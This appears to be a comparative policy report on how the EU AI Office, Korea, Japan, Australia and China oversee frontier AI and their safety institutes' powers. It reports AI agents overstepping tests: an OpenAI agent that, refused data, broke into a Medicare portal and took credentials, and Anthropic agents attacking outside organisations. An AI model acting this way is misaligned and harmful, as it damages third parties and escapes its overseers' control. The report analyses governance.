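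The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model developers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that they were titled "Simple request for information" but were not as simple as that suggests. Developers of models with systemic risk got extra questions about their duties under Article 55.

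Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that a company may decline to answer a simple request about an AI system. Article 91, which covers models, makes no such exception, and a developer that fails to comply can be fined.

Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, announced the requests that weekend. They went to more than 30 companies around the world, including some in China, but the Commission did not name them. It is not entirely clear how many had to answer questions about safety. Mondaq describes one set of requests on safety and security and another, to more than 30 companies, on copyright and training data, while Arab48 reported in October that the Commission was reviewing more than 30 companies' replies about safety. The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) calls a request a preliminary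 step before a possible investigation.

#### The OpenAI and Anthropic incidents

The Commission's most serious questions concern the break-in at Hugging Face and the three organisations that Anthropic's models attacked during tests. Both companies told the Commission about the incidents before they became public, according to officials quoted by Euronext. This slightly eases the worry that companies will stop talking to a body that can help fine them. But the enforcement powers had not yet taken effect, and both companies had already promised under the Code to report serious incidents.

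Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report, says that the AI Office judged the documents volunteered by OpenAI and Anthropic insufficient and sent both companies formal requests for more. Virkkunen confirmed this at a summit in Dublin in October. She said the requests covered security, external evaluation and how the companies monitored the use of their models, and that the Commission stood "ready to take all necessary steps".

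Uuk, citing the news site Rapporteur, reports that in November the Commission asked for more information on how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new frontier models were becoming harder to monitor. Both companies had replied by 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*.

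On 4 December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or perhaps January. The report relied on anonymous sources. A spokesperson said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. That was still the position on 6 December, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026).

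### How much the powers are worth

On paper, the AI Office has stronger powers than AISI or the US centre, but it is less clear how well it could use them against a company that resisted.

#### Staff

Before the AI Office's powers began, 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Pisonero Hernández, a journalist at the news agency Agence Europe. AISI has more than twice as many people and no law to enforce. The AI Office's staff also have to read replies from dozens of companies, write decisions that will stand up in court and advise firms on how to comply.

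At the end of July, the Commission responded to concerns about the Office's capacity by announcing 38 additional staff to monitor AI companies. If all of them work on safety, the number of safety staff will roughly double, though some will presumably work on other parts of the Act. The Commission also announced in *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* that the Office had appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, to advise on testing.

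A small office can still make large companies answer questions, but it may struggle to tell whether the answers are true. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, several European research and campaign groups complain that the most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves. If a developer reports that a model failed a test on biological weapons, the AI Office needs someone who can repeat the test and judge whether the developer made a serious effort.

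#### Outside evaluators

The Commission can hire outside experts, either by appointing members of the scientific panel directly or by choosing others after a public call. Developers can object to an expert who seems biased or careless with confidential information. These appointments give the AI Office skills that it could not easily recruit and needs only occasionally, such as virology.

Experts who are both qualified and independent are hard to find. Before appointing one, the Commission has to consider any contracts the expert has had with AI developers over at least the previous twelve months. The rules do not exclude everyone with such a contract, but many good evaluators, such as Irregular, earn their living from the companies they would be testing. Irregular tested Claude for Anthropic and left the test environment open. An expert working for the Commission could make the same mistake,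 possibly with a copy of the model's weights. The procedural rules require experts to have proper security, but they do not make anyone outside the Commission responsible for inspecting the tests.

AISI could help, since it has the staff and the experience. But developers might give it access to fewer models if its findings could be used in a European case against them.

#### Before a model reaches the EU market

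The AI Office's authority is least certain over models that are not on sale. The Act applies to developers that place a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever they are based, and exempts research. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that some lawyers doubt that the Act covers the incidents, because both companies' agents were taking part in tests when they attacked outsiders.

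A Commission official, quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, said that the Commission would not apply the rules during testing. The official added that the Act would apply if a model escaped and affected the EU market, and said this had happened with Hugging Face. This second reading is rather bold, because an agent that breaks into a company's computers has harmed that company, but nobody has put the agent on the market in the ordinary sense.

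The other answer is that the companies may have failed to assess the risks of their internal research, as Bloomberg's sources put it. The text supports this better, since Article 55 mentions risks from development as well as from sale and use. Virkkunen also says that the rules cover a model's whole life cycle. The argument is fairly strong if the agents ran on a model the company was already selling in Europe, or on a version of one, and weaker if they ran on an experimental model the company never intended to release. The Commission may have to settle this question in court before it can fine anyone over the July incidents.

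A developer can also keep a model out of Europe. If Anthropic did not place Mythos 5.1 on the EU market, the AI Office probably had no more right to test it than AISI did, despite the difference in their powers. The Commission could investigate Anthropic's other models, but it would have to justify each request by what it needed to know about those models.

The US government may also influence the Commission through trade. The AI Office can recommend a fine, but the decision belongs to the Commission, which also handles the EU's trade relations with the United States. Donald Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies, and Bloomberg expects formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic to increase the tension. The commissioners could decide that the first big case under the Act is not worth a trade dispute, even if the AI Office's staff thought the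 evidence was good.

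## Korea and Japan: institutes alongside a national AI act

Korea and Japan both had AI safety institutes before they had AI acts. Korea's act, in force since January 2026, gave its institute a basis in law, while Japan's 2025 act does not mention its institute. Neither act lets the institute give companies orders. Korea's science ministry can, but the maximum fine for disobeying is about $20,000, and Japan's act does not provide for fines.

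### The Korean institute and Article 12

The Ministry of Science and ICT opened Korea's AI Safety Institute in Pangyo, south of Seoul, on 27 November 2024. The institute signed agreements with 24 companies, universities and research bodies, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Global Solidarity and Public-Private Cooperation Hub*. A month later the National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act, which merged 19 bills and took effect on 22 January 2026.

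Article 12 makes the science minister responsible for establishing, designating or operating the institute, according to the Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act*, so the institute answers to the ministry that enforces the act. Its head, Myuhng-Joo Kim, called it a sherpa. CoinGeek, a trade news site, quotes a translation of the act that gives the institute's purpose as securing AI safety by "protecting people's lives". Its tasks under the act include analysing AI risks, evaluating safety, and cooperating with others on both.

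The Korea AI Safety Institute's *AI Safety Policy* page lists its tasks as advising companies on safety, assessing the effects of new AI technology, responding to national security risks and supporting the government's AI committee. Companies do not have to follow the advice.

*One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025), by the American think tank ITIF, recommends amending Article 12 to authorise the institute to test AI systems after their release, monitor failures and publish what it finds. Writing these tasks into law would make them harder for a minister to cancel, though the request is modest, since anybody can test a product that is on sale. In June 2026, American officials stopped the US centre from publishing its assessments simply by instructing it to.

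### Safety duties on the largest models

Article 32 sets the duties for AI systems above the compute threshold. The act leaves the number to an enforcement decree, which the president signed the day before the act took effect. The threshold is 10^26 operations, and a system must also use state-of-the-art technology and pose a risk of broad and serious harm to people's lives, safety or basic rights. A developer whose system meets all three conditions has to:

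- identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life;
- set up a way of monitoring safety incidents and responding to them;
- send the results to the science minister.

The third duty is probably the most useful to the government, because the ministry gets the information without having to suspect anyone of wrongdoing. The act also applies to companies abroad whose AI affects Korean users. A foreign company with no office in Korea has to appoint a representative there if it passes one of several thresholds, such as an average of a million Korean users. The representative submits the safety results.

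The ministry, not the institute, enforces all this. The Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea’s New AI Framework Act* describes the procedure. If the ministry suspects a breach, it can inspect the company's premises and compel it to hand over data. If it confirms the breach, it can order the company to stop and correct the violation. A company that ignores the order can be fined up to 30 million won (about $20,300).

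A developer that neglects its duties under Article 32 risks a fine only if it also disobeys an order. The Forum lists only two other offences that lead to a fine: failing to tell users that a product runs on certain kinds of AI, and failing to appoint a representative. The law firm Cooley (2026) adds refusing an inspection. If Cooley is right, a company could keep inspectors away from its most dangerous model and face only a small fine.

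Korea's maximum fine of $20,300 equals about thirteen seconds of revenue for a developer with $50 billion in annual revenue. The EU's maximum fine would equal eleven days of revenue for the same company. A Korean company that hopes to sell to the government has other reasons to obey an order, but those reasons are weaker for a developer in California.

#### The grace period

The ministry has mostly suspended even this fine, promising in November 2025 a grace period of at least a year. Companies wanted it to suspend the duties too, but it refused (Yoo, *South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management*, December 2025). Developers have therefore had to comply since January 2026, but the ministry does not normally check whether they do. According to The Korea Herald's *Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world*, it will also carry out no investigations during the grace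 period, which it may extend.

Enforcement can begin in late January 2027 at the earliest, except in cases of serious harm, which the ministry could investigate and fine sooner. The US International Trade Administration gives loss of life and human rights violations as examples.

#### Did any model qualify?

In January 2026 the Korean government believed that no model, in Korea or abroad, met the conditions for the safety duties. The EU's duties for models with systemic risk had applied since August 2025 and already covered some models, but Korean officials presented theirs as the first of their kind in the world.

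No Korean model was close to 10^26 operations at the time. Outside estimates put a few American models above it, including recent versions of GPT and Grok, but these are guesses because developers rarely publish the figure. The ministry may have relied on the two other conditions to exclude such models, or it may not have known how much compute they had used.

The ministry's January assessment that no model qualified also predates Claude Mythos Preview, GPT-6 Astra and the other developments that worried governments in 2026. A model that can take over a simulated company network without help is surely state of the art, and it could plausibly endanger a hospital. If the ministry still believed in December that no model qualified, it would need a better reason than it had in January.

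#### Bills to change the act

Korean legislators have begun looking for another way to cover such models. 안 (2026), in *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건*, counted nine bills to amend the act between 22 June and 3 August. One, from the conservative Kim Sung-won and nine colleagues, would let the state designate and manage high-risk models that could seriously threaten national security or public safety. Its sponsors argue that the present act lacks a proper system for dealing with cyber threats from these models.

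Designation would let the government act on what a model can do, and the institute's tests would be an obvious source of evidence. Now, a developer that trains a model that is very good at hacking with slightly less than 10^26 operations has no duties under Article 32, whatever the institute finds. The EU solved a similar problem by letting the Commission move a model into the stricter tier of the EU's rules.

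Another bill, from Kim Hyun of the Democratic Party, would make companies set limits in advance on what an AI agent may do and manage the risks of connecting it to outside systems. Both bills were still at an early stage in August. The amendments in effect by then deal with other matters. Edaily's *AI기본법 시행 반년…‘세계 두 번째’ 타이틀 뒤 남은 과제는* (2026) reports that since 21 July public bodies have had to give priority to AI products when buying, and that there is new support for people who have trouble using AI.

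### Japan's AI Promotion Act

Japan's act, which took full effect on 1 September 2025, is mainly about promoting AI. The prime minister chairs an AI Strategic Headquarters, which includes every cabinet minister and drafts a national AI plan. The act has no compute threshold and no separate class of frontier models.

Japan's act puts one duty on business, in Article 7, under which companies that develop, sell or use AI "must cooperate with the measures implemented by the national government" (Japanese Law Translation, *Act on Promotion of Research and Development*, 2025, English text). Article 13 requires the government to write guidelines in line with international norms, and neither article sets a penalty.

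Article 16 is the closest the act comes to a power of investigation. Under it, the government analyses cases in which somebody has infringed citizens' rights or interests by developing or using AI for a wrongful purpose or in an inappropriate way, then gives guidance and advice based on its findings. Chambers and Partners' *AI Regulation in Japan* adds that the government may publicly disclose information about the company involved.

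Suppose an app produces fake videos in which well-known doctors recommend a useless medicine. Officials could study how the app works, ask its maker for an explanation and advise the company to block videos of real people. If the company refused, officials could warn the public. They could not use the act to search the company's office or take the app off the market, though the police might have a case under another law.

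### Where the Japanese institute sits

Japan set up its institute in February 2024. Twelve ministries and agencies and five related bodies take part in it, according to Japan AI Safety Institute (2026). Its secretariat is in the Innovation Platform Agency (IPA), which the economy ministry and the Digital Agency oversee. A council led by the Cabinet Office reviews government policy for the institute, and a steering committee under the institute's director, Akiko Murakami, deals with projects. Murakami is also an executive at Sompo, an insurance group.

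The Japan AI Safety Institute's *National Status Report on AI Safety in Japan 2025* (2026) describes the institute as a virtual organisation and complains that its many layers make it hard to respond quickly. The institute also struggles to hire, partly because of the limits on civil servants' pay and conditions. In March 2026 it had about 30 staff, some of them part-time. The Japanese institute put AISI's staff at about 200, twice the New York Times' figure, so the two counts probably include different people.

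An advantage of involving many ministries is that if the institute learns that a model can find flaws in hospital software, the health ministry and the police are already on its council.

#### Guides for companies that test their own systems

The institute has mostly helped companies test their own AI. It has published two main guides. One lists what an evaluation should look at, and a revision in March 2025 added material on systems that handle images and sound as well as text. The other explains red-teaming and includes detailed procedures that the institute developed by attacking a prototype.

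Companies found it difficult to turn this advice into tests, so in September 2025 the institute released free software with test questions, which companies can adapt to their own products. About ten companies joined a group to improve the software. The institute has also set up working groups on robots and healthcare, where a safe answer depends on details that a general test would miss.

The Japanese institute's work covers more than AISI's does. The institute defines AI safety to include fairness, privacy and transparency, and it writes its guides for any business that builds or sells an AI system. The guides are probably more useful to a hospital choosing a chatbot than to someone testing whether a new model could carry out an attack.

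### New work for the institute in 2026

Japan also wants its institute to evaluate AI models. Its first national AI plan, which the cabinet approved in December 2025, called for technical evaluations and an immediate doubling of the institute's staff. In the March report, the institute planned to build an environment for testing other organisations' AI and then to evaluate how people could misuse frontier models.

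Then Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April, and the government revised its plan after little more than six months. A June draft put the institute in charge of evaluating AI's cyber abilities, according to Asia Today's *日정부, AI 사이버공격 대비 강화…외국정부와 최신모델 평가 협력*. The institute would work with developers and foreign governments to get access to the newest models, and the government would press software makers to fix their products based on the results. The cabinet approved the revision on 14 July, with a promise to expand the institute's capabilities substantially, according to Nation Thailand's *Japan strengthens AI cyber defences in revised national plan*.

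More staff will help the institute only if it has models to test, and getting access to them is the difficult part. The institute had signed a memorandum of cooperation with Anthropic in October 2025, but the following April AISI was the only government body outside the United States to get Mythos Preview for safety testing. A memorandum may make a company more willing to share a model, but it evidently does not give a country priority.

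The institute also plans to give technical help with investigations under Article 16, for example into deepfakes and copyright infringement, and to supply information that would help keep high-risk AI products from spreading. The government remains responsible for the investigations. The institute's role in them is based on plans and policy, which a later cabinet could change without parliament's approval.

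Japan has also been cautious about international commitments. Speaking online to a meeting France hosted in November, Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi said countries had to cooperate on AI security and offered to host a summit. But Japan did not sign the closing document. Minoru Kihara, the chief cabinet secretary, explained it was too early to settle on a particular approach, according to the Egyptian news site El Balad.

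The Korean and Japanese AI safety institutes held their first joint technical workshop on 8 and 9 October, with 30 participants (春夏冬, 2026, *日韓のAI安全機関が初の合同技術会合 2日間で30人、韓国側はマルチモーダル・レッドチーミングを紹介*). The Korean side presented its work on evaluating models, including red-teaming of multimodal models.

### What happens when an institute finds a serious danger

Neither institute can act on a dangerous result by itself, so what matters is who else can.

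| | Korea | Japan |
|---|---|---|
| Institute's place in the AI act | Article 12 | None |
| Who can investigate a company | The science ministry, with inspections and compulsory requests for data | The government, with the company's cooperation |
| Who can order a change | The science ministry | Nobody under the act |
| Penalty under the act | Up to 30 million won for ignoring an order | None, though the government may publish information about the company |

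In a hypothetical case, both institutes test the same American chatbot in December 2026 and find that it can guide a beginner through an attack on a hospital's computers. The chatbot is sold in both countries, and nobody has yet used it for such an attack.

In Korea, the institute reports the danger to the science ministry, which has to link it to a duty that the developer may have broken. The ministry can argue that the developer failed to reduce an obvious risk only if the model meets the three conditions of Article 32, which include a compute threshold. The act's rules on high-impact AI are unlikely to help, because they apply to AI used in areas such as healthcare and energy, and using a general chatbot to attack a hospital does not make it a medical system.

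Even with a good case, the ministry would have to decide whether a threat to patients' lives is serious enough for the exception to the grace period, or whether it has to wait until somebody is hurt. If it went ahead, it could inspect the company's Korean office, demand documents and order the company to fix or suspend the service. The company would probably comply, since fixing a filter costs little and a public fight over hospital safety would hurt its reputation. If it refused, the ministry could fine it $20,300.

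In Japan, the institute's finding would reach the Cabinet Office and the ministries on its council. Article 16 is about cases where someone has already infringed people's rights, which hasn't happened here. But it also allows "other research and studies" and "other necessary measures", so officials could probably justify contacting the developer and advising it to strengthen its safeguards. The developer would have a duty to cooperate but would face no penalty for refusing.

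The government's main threat is publicity, which works badly in this case. Publicity works against a company that cheats its customers, because the customers leave. But announcing that a particular chatbot is very good at hacking hospitals would also attract criminals, so officials would have to criticise the company without revealing too much about why.

Japan's better option is to protect the hospitals. The government can tell them and their software suppliers which flaws the chatbot found and ask for quick repairs. This does not require the developer's help, and it also protects against the next model with the same abilities. It would work much less well for a model that helped people make a nerve agent, because people's vulnerability to poison can't be fixed with a software update.

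### Should the sanctions be light?

Both governments deliberately chose light sanctions. Korean officials say their approach is meant to help companies comply, not to punish them. Japan hopes to attract investment, and Law.asia reports that its plan comes with ¥1 trillion (about $6.3 billion) in public money over five years. A company deciding where to build an AI business may prefer a country where officials respond to an honest mistake by contacting the company instead of penalizing it.

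The rules are also new, and many companies do not understand them. Mok (2026) reports in *South Korea May Regret Being First with New AI Law* that, in a survey of 101 Korean AI start-ups, 98% had no system for complying with the act and nearly half did not know its details. Heavy fines in the first year would have punished many small firms for failing to read a complicated decree. Mok also argues that a country that regulates first cannot learn from other countries' mistakes. Light sanctions limit the damage a badly written rule can do.

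Another argument for Japan's approach is that other laws still apply. The AI Promotion Act has no fines, but a company that steals personal data or helps commit fraud can still face punishment under those laws. People who expect AI to cure diseases and relieve a shortage of workers will also see harm in any rule that delays it.

IAPP, however, argues that the Korean government set out to neutralise its own law by postponing the consequences and narrowing its reach. It quotes official documents in which the grace period is meant to have an "effect identical to a regulatory moratorium". The government also added "strategy" to the national AI committee's name, which IAPP takes as a sign that it cares more about growth than oversight.

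The argument about learning is also weaker than it seems, because a regulator learns a good deal from inspections and mandatory company reports. In 2026 the Korean ministry generally did not carry out inspections, and it said in January that no model was subject to the duty to report safety results. After a year, it may have learned more about what confuses start-ups without learning much about frontier models.

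The case for light sanctions is good for small companies but weak for frontier developers. None of the start-ups in the survey is likely to train a model with 10^26 operations, so their difficulties don't justify light fines for the few companies that do. A fixed maximum of 30 million won could hurt a firm with five employees but is negligible for OpenAI. Without raising fines for start-ups, Korea could keep the present fine for labelling mistakes and set the fine for breaches of Article 32 as a share of revenue, as the EU does.

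Japan would have to change more, because it places no duty on frontier developers that a fine could enforce. Its government relied on voluntary compliance partly because it expected officials to have time to investigate and advise a company that behaved badly. According to Asia Today's *‘해킹하는 AI’ 등장 日 비상…금융·전력·통신 방어 강화*, Mythos Preview spread doubts in Japan about leaving so much to companies. In response, the revised plan strengthened cyber defences and enlarged the institute, but it left the act unchanged. The act requires the government to review the law's operation and take account of what other countries do, so ministers could add a reporting duty without admitting that they had been wrong in 2025.

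## Australia and China: institutes without a general AI act

Neither Australia nor China has a general AI act, and neither country's AI safety body can give companies orders. Australia's institute is a small branch of a government department, while China's counterpart is an association of research bodies. China also has a regulator that can block a chatbot's public release until it passes a review. Australia plans to create a regulator for frontier AI in 2027.

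### A branch of the industry department

Tim Ayres, the industry minister, and Andrew Charlton, the assistant minister for technology, announced the Australian institute on 25 November 2025. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Establishing the Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2026), a set of briefings released under freedom of information law, puts the institute's budget at A$29.8 million over four years, or roughly US$5 million a year. That is about half the regular budget of the US centre.

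The institute has four teams. One looks for new risks, one tests models, one advises government agencies, and one works with regulators and tracks whether they act on the risks it reports. The department expected in-house tests of frontier models to begin by the end of April 2026. According to its *About us* page, the Australian AI Safety Institute also works with the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's electronic intelligence and cybersecurity agency, and has memorandums of understanding with frontier AI developers. Its first publication, in August 2026, was a study of what can go wrong when AI agents from different organisations interact. The Gradient Institute, an outside body, wrote it, according to GovTech Review's *Government report explores risks and controls for AI agents* (2026).

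Ministers also want the institute to point out gaps in the law and help regulators act together. Suppose its testers find that a shopping agent signs people up for subscriptions they never agreed to. The institute would tell the consumer regulator, check later whether the regulator had acted, and advise ministers if the law did not cover agents. The regulator would decide whether to take the company to court.

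### Why the government chose existing laws

Ed Husic, a former industry minister, had proposed mandatory guardrails for high-risk uses of AI. The National AI Plan of December 2025 dropped them and relied on laws that apply regardless of the technology used, such as those on privacy, consumer protection and discrimination. Ayres and Charlton considered these laws strong and adaptable, and wanted to limit the risks of AI without losing its economic benefits.

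The government also had an administrative reason for dividing up the work. In a reply to a Senate inquiry, the Australian Government (2026) observed that AI cuts across every sector and every minister's portfolio. According to the reply, safety priorities are also split among ministers, with the communications minister leading on a planned duty for AI companies to design safe products and the attorney-general on privacy.

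Experts disagreed about the plan. IDM's *AI Safety Takes Backseat in National Plan* quotes Niloufer Selvadurai, a law professor who welcomed looking for gaps in existing law first because people use AI in many different ways. Rebecca Johnson, an AI ethicist at the University of Sydney, compared the approach to regulating drones with road rules.

Selvadurai's argument works well for familiar harms. A bank that rejects loan applicants because of their race breaks the law whether a clerk or a computer makes the decision, and a separate AI rule might only add confusion. The argument is much weaker for frontier models. None of the laws the government listed required a developer in California to test a model for hacking ability, or to tell anyone in Australia if it lost control of one of its agents.

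### Would the institute "ensure" that companies obey the law?

Some press reports described a much more powerful body. Pollock (2025), in *AI Safety Institute to ensure AI company compliance*, reported that the institute's work would include ensuring that AI companies followed Australian law. iTnews' *Labor bets on agency to monitor AI companies* called it an industry watchdog, but added that the government had not explained what this would entail.

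The journalists' claim had a basis in *Establishment of Australian AI Safety Institute*, in which ministers Ayres and Charlton promised that the institute would have the "capability to ensure AI companies are compliant with Australian law". They probably meant technical skill that regulators could draw on, but the sentence is easy to read as a promise of enforcement. Australia's main union federation welcomed the institute as a way to hold developers accountable.

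Three months later, a departmental briefing for Charlton stated that the institute "is not a compliance or enforcement body, has no statutory powers" and would not advise the public. So the headlines were wrong about what the institute could do, largely because of the ministers' wording.

### The breach of the Medicare portal

In June 2026 OpenAI asked an experimental agent to find out how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in the state of Victoria. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from a national health statistics agency. It then found a way to run its own commands on the server of a website that publishes statistics from Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the agent "didn't accept 'no' for an answer".

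The website held no individual medical records, and ministers called the damage minor. They were more alarmed by how long the news took to reach them. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the delay from emails and text messages that the government gave to parliament.

| Date in Australia | What happened |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the breach, during a review of past tests |
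| 10 September | OpenAI emails a mailbox where the public can report security flaws to Services Australia, which runs Medicare |
| 11 September | Staff find the email, almost 36 hours after it arrived |
| 15 September | Services Australia confirms that the flaw exists |
| About 19 September | The prime minister's office, the national cybersecurity coordinator and the AI Safety Institute learn of the breach |
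| 24 September | Albanese announces it |

OpenAI caused most of the delay, but the government took nine days to tell its own AI specialists. The company had no legal duty to write to the institute, and the Services Australia staff who found the email treated it as an ordinary software flaw.

OpenAI's first account was also incomplete. Its email said there was no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, such as passwords and keys. But the company's later statement, reported in IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), listed credentials among what the model had retrieved. Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles had at first described the agents' visits to three other government websites as entirely normal. According to the same statement, agents had used an exposed access key to query a Victorian health system and received configuration details and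 logs from a crime statistics site in New South Wales.

#### Who investigated, and under which law

Services Australia examined the flaw first. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that after the announcement, the government set up a taskforce and began a forensic investigation with help from the Australian Signals Directorate. The prime minister's department led a rapid review by several agencies. In October a parliamentary committee questioned OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, who agreed that the breach might have gone undiscovered if the company had not reported it.

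ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’ to reveal agents* explains that the taskforce had to consider whether OpenAI had broken Australia's cybercrime law, which prohibits breaking into computers. Government sources thought this unlikely, according to The Insider's *Австралия ужесточает контроль над ИИ после взлома госпортала агентом OpenAI*, a Russian report citing the Australian broadcaster ABC. Such offences usually depend on what a person knew and intended, and it seems nobody at OpenAI had decided to attack the portal.

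The federal police said in November that they had received no formal report of a crime, had not opened an investigation and saw no need for further action. Albanese did not answer directly when a journalist asked whether OpenAI had avoided charges because it had broken no law.

The AI Safety Institute had no leading role in any of this. It could advise the other agencies, but it had no authority to demand the agent's logs from OpenAI or question the company's staff. Neither better funding nor more testing of products on the market would have changed that. The agent ran on an internal model that OpenAI never meant to release, so the institute would have had no reason to know the model existed.

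More staff would still have helped the institute check OpenAI's account. According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, the company was spending more than US$500,000 a day using AI to search its records for similar incidents. The institute's annual budget would cover about ten days of that spending.

### The planned regulator

Australia had begun to move away from relying on existing laws before it knew about the breach. In July, in *AI in Australia's interests*, Albanese, Ayres and Charlton promised to legislate national AI standards and created an Office of AI in the prime minister's department. The plan was mostly about data centres' use of electricity and water, with little on dangerous models.

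After the breach, safety became a much larger part of the plan. In a speech in Sydney on 8 October, Charlton argued that voluntary codes are often too weak when companies are under pressure from competitors, while detailed rules go out of date with each generation of models. He preferred a standard for how a company manages risk, as in workplace safety and banking supervision. The company would find, test and document the dangers of its own models, and the government would judge how well it did this. This approach should stay useful for longer than a list of forbidden abilities, but it requires officials who can tell whether a long risk assessment is also thorough.

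On 10 November the government announced a regulator for frontier AI. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists six proposed duties. Companies would have to secure their models during development and use, manage serious risks, allow independent evaluation, report incidents quickly, publish a safety framework, and adapt as standards change.

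The AI Safety Institute would carry out the independent assessments, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, and the regulator could penalise a company that refused them. Byrne's committee proposed much the same division of roles for Britain eight days later.

The government also accepted all 18 recommendations of the rapid review, including one to consider a new offence of failing to prevent harm by an AI model. Prosecutors would have to prove that the company had not taken reasonable steps to stop its model from causing the harm, but not that anybody intended it. Under such an offence, OpenAI would have had to defend its decision to release an agent without the usual safeguards onto the internet.

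Another recommendation was to explore limits on how the government may use what companies report about incidents and near misses. Such limits matter because OpenAI discovered the breach itself, and a company that expects prosecution may be less willing to search its old records. But if the protection is too generous, a careless company could escape punishment by confessing. A sensible compromise would protect the content of a prompt report but let the authorities build a case from other evidence.

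The duties would apply to any frontier AI company that wants to operate in Australia, and would cover development as well as use. Covering development would, in theory, avoid the argument in Europe over whether the EU's act covers a model still in testing. But Australia, like Britain, would have difficulty enforcing the duties against a laboratory in California.

Many details are undecided, including which companies would be covered, how large the penalties would be and what "rapidly" means. The government expected to give more details by the end of 2026 and introduce a bill in parliament in 2027. The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, asked where the people able to test these models would come from, a fair question given the institute's budget of US$5 million a year.

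### China's association and its internet regulator

The China AI Safety and Development Association introduced itself internationally in February 2025, around the time of the Paris AI summit. Its members include Tsinghua University, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and a research academy under the industry ministry. It represents China in exchanges with foreign safety institutes, although China does not belong to their international network. The association has no power to demand a model or punish a company. Its members employ most of the researchers and run most of the laboratories.

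This arrangement lets foreign institutes talk to Chinese experts without negotiating with a regulator. Some of those experts also advise the government, so their views may reach officials. But the association cannot make a Chinese company delay a dangerous release at a foreign government's request.

The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, does have such powers. It led the drafting of the 2023 interim measures on generative AI, which People's Daily Online's *Legal tools essential for AI regulation* calls the country's first AI management regulation. The measures apply to services for the public in mainland China. Providers must complete a security assessment and register their algorithms if their services could influence public opinion or mobilise people. Officials interpret this condition broadly enough to include ordinary chatbots.

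In practice, a company that wants to launch a chatbot based on its own model goes through these steps:

1. It tests the model against a national standard and writes up the results.
2. It submits the documents to the Administration's provincial office, where officials can try the model themselves.
3. The national office reviews the case and, if satisfied, adds the service to a public register.
4. The company launches the service. Officials can still inspect it, demand information about its training data and algorithms, and order it to suspend the service if it breaks the rules.

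By the end of 2024, the Administration had registered 302 services in this way.

#### What the review looks for

The review mostly covers what a chatbot says. The technical standard of February 2024 listed 31 risks, beginning with content that violates "core socialist values", such as calls to overthrow the political system. Other risks included discrimination, theft of trade secrets and invasion of privacy. A company had to prepare at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90% of the answers in a sample had to be acceptable. The company also needed a set of questions the model should refuse, and the model had to refuse at least 95% of those it was asked.

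Such a test would catch a chatbot that insults ethnic minorities or discusses the Tiananmen Square massacre. It would be much less likely to catch a polite, politically careful model that could take over a hospital's network, because reading a sample of answers does not reveal that ability. The Administration has also supported a voluntary framework that discusses weapons and loss of control, but companies can launch a chatbot without meeting it.

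The review also does not cover models that a company develops or uses without offering them to the Chinese public. If a Chinese developer's experimental agent broke into a foreign health portal, as OpenAI's did, the agent would never have gone through the review. Chinese laws against hacking might apply, but only after the attack.

### Faster legislation and life-cycle standards

China has so far regulated AI through separate rules for particular problems. Mondaq's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Governance Calls For Effective Legislation* defends this approach as a way to gain experience before writing a general law, and recommends moving the rules on security assessment and algorithm registration into higher-level legislation over the next three to five years. A revised Cybersecurity Law with some provisions on AI took effect in January 2026. In May, the vice minister of justice, Wu Zeng,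 named comprehensive AI legislation as one of the year's priorities, according to Global Times' *China to speed up legislation on development of AI, low-altitude economy*.

On 3 November Wang Ruomeng, an official at China's economic planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, said work on AI legislation was speeding up. Báo Mới's *Trung Quốc dự định ban hành bộ tiêu chuẩn về quản lý*, a Vietnamese news report, describes plans for safety standards that cover a model from development to use. Developers and operators would have to manage risks better and disclose safety problems, incidents and security flaws. Companies would get a transition period, and some could try out products under relaxed rules.

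Development standards could cover the experimental models that the current review misses, and disclosing incidents would bring China closer to what Australia is planning. Wang also said China would keep encouraging open AI development. That makes checks during development more important, because nobody can recall an open-weight model once it is released.

The report on Wang's plan mentions no role for the association or any other testing body. In May, the planning agency and the market regulator issued guidelines on AI measurement that come closest to providing one. They call for technical standards and a measurement services industry, which could give Chinese laboratories more work, but they are mainly about improving the quality of AI and its use in industry.

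Hundreds of services have been through China's compulsory review before release, and Chinese developers have still produced models only months behind the American frontier. For countries considering a similar requirement, this weakens the claim that any such check would cripple an AI industry. However, a review of dangerous abilities could cause longer delays, because sampling a chatbot's answers takes much less work than spending weeks finding out whether it can help a novice make a virus.

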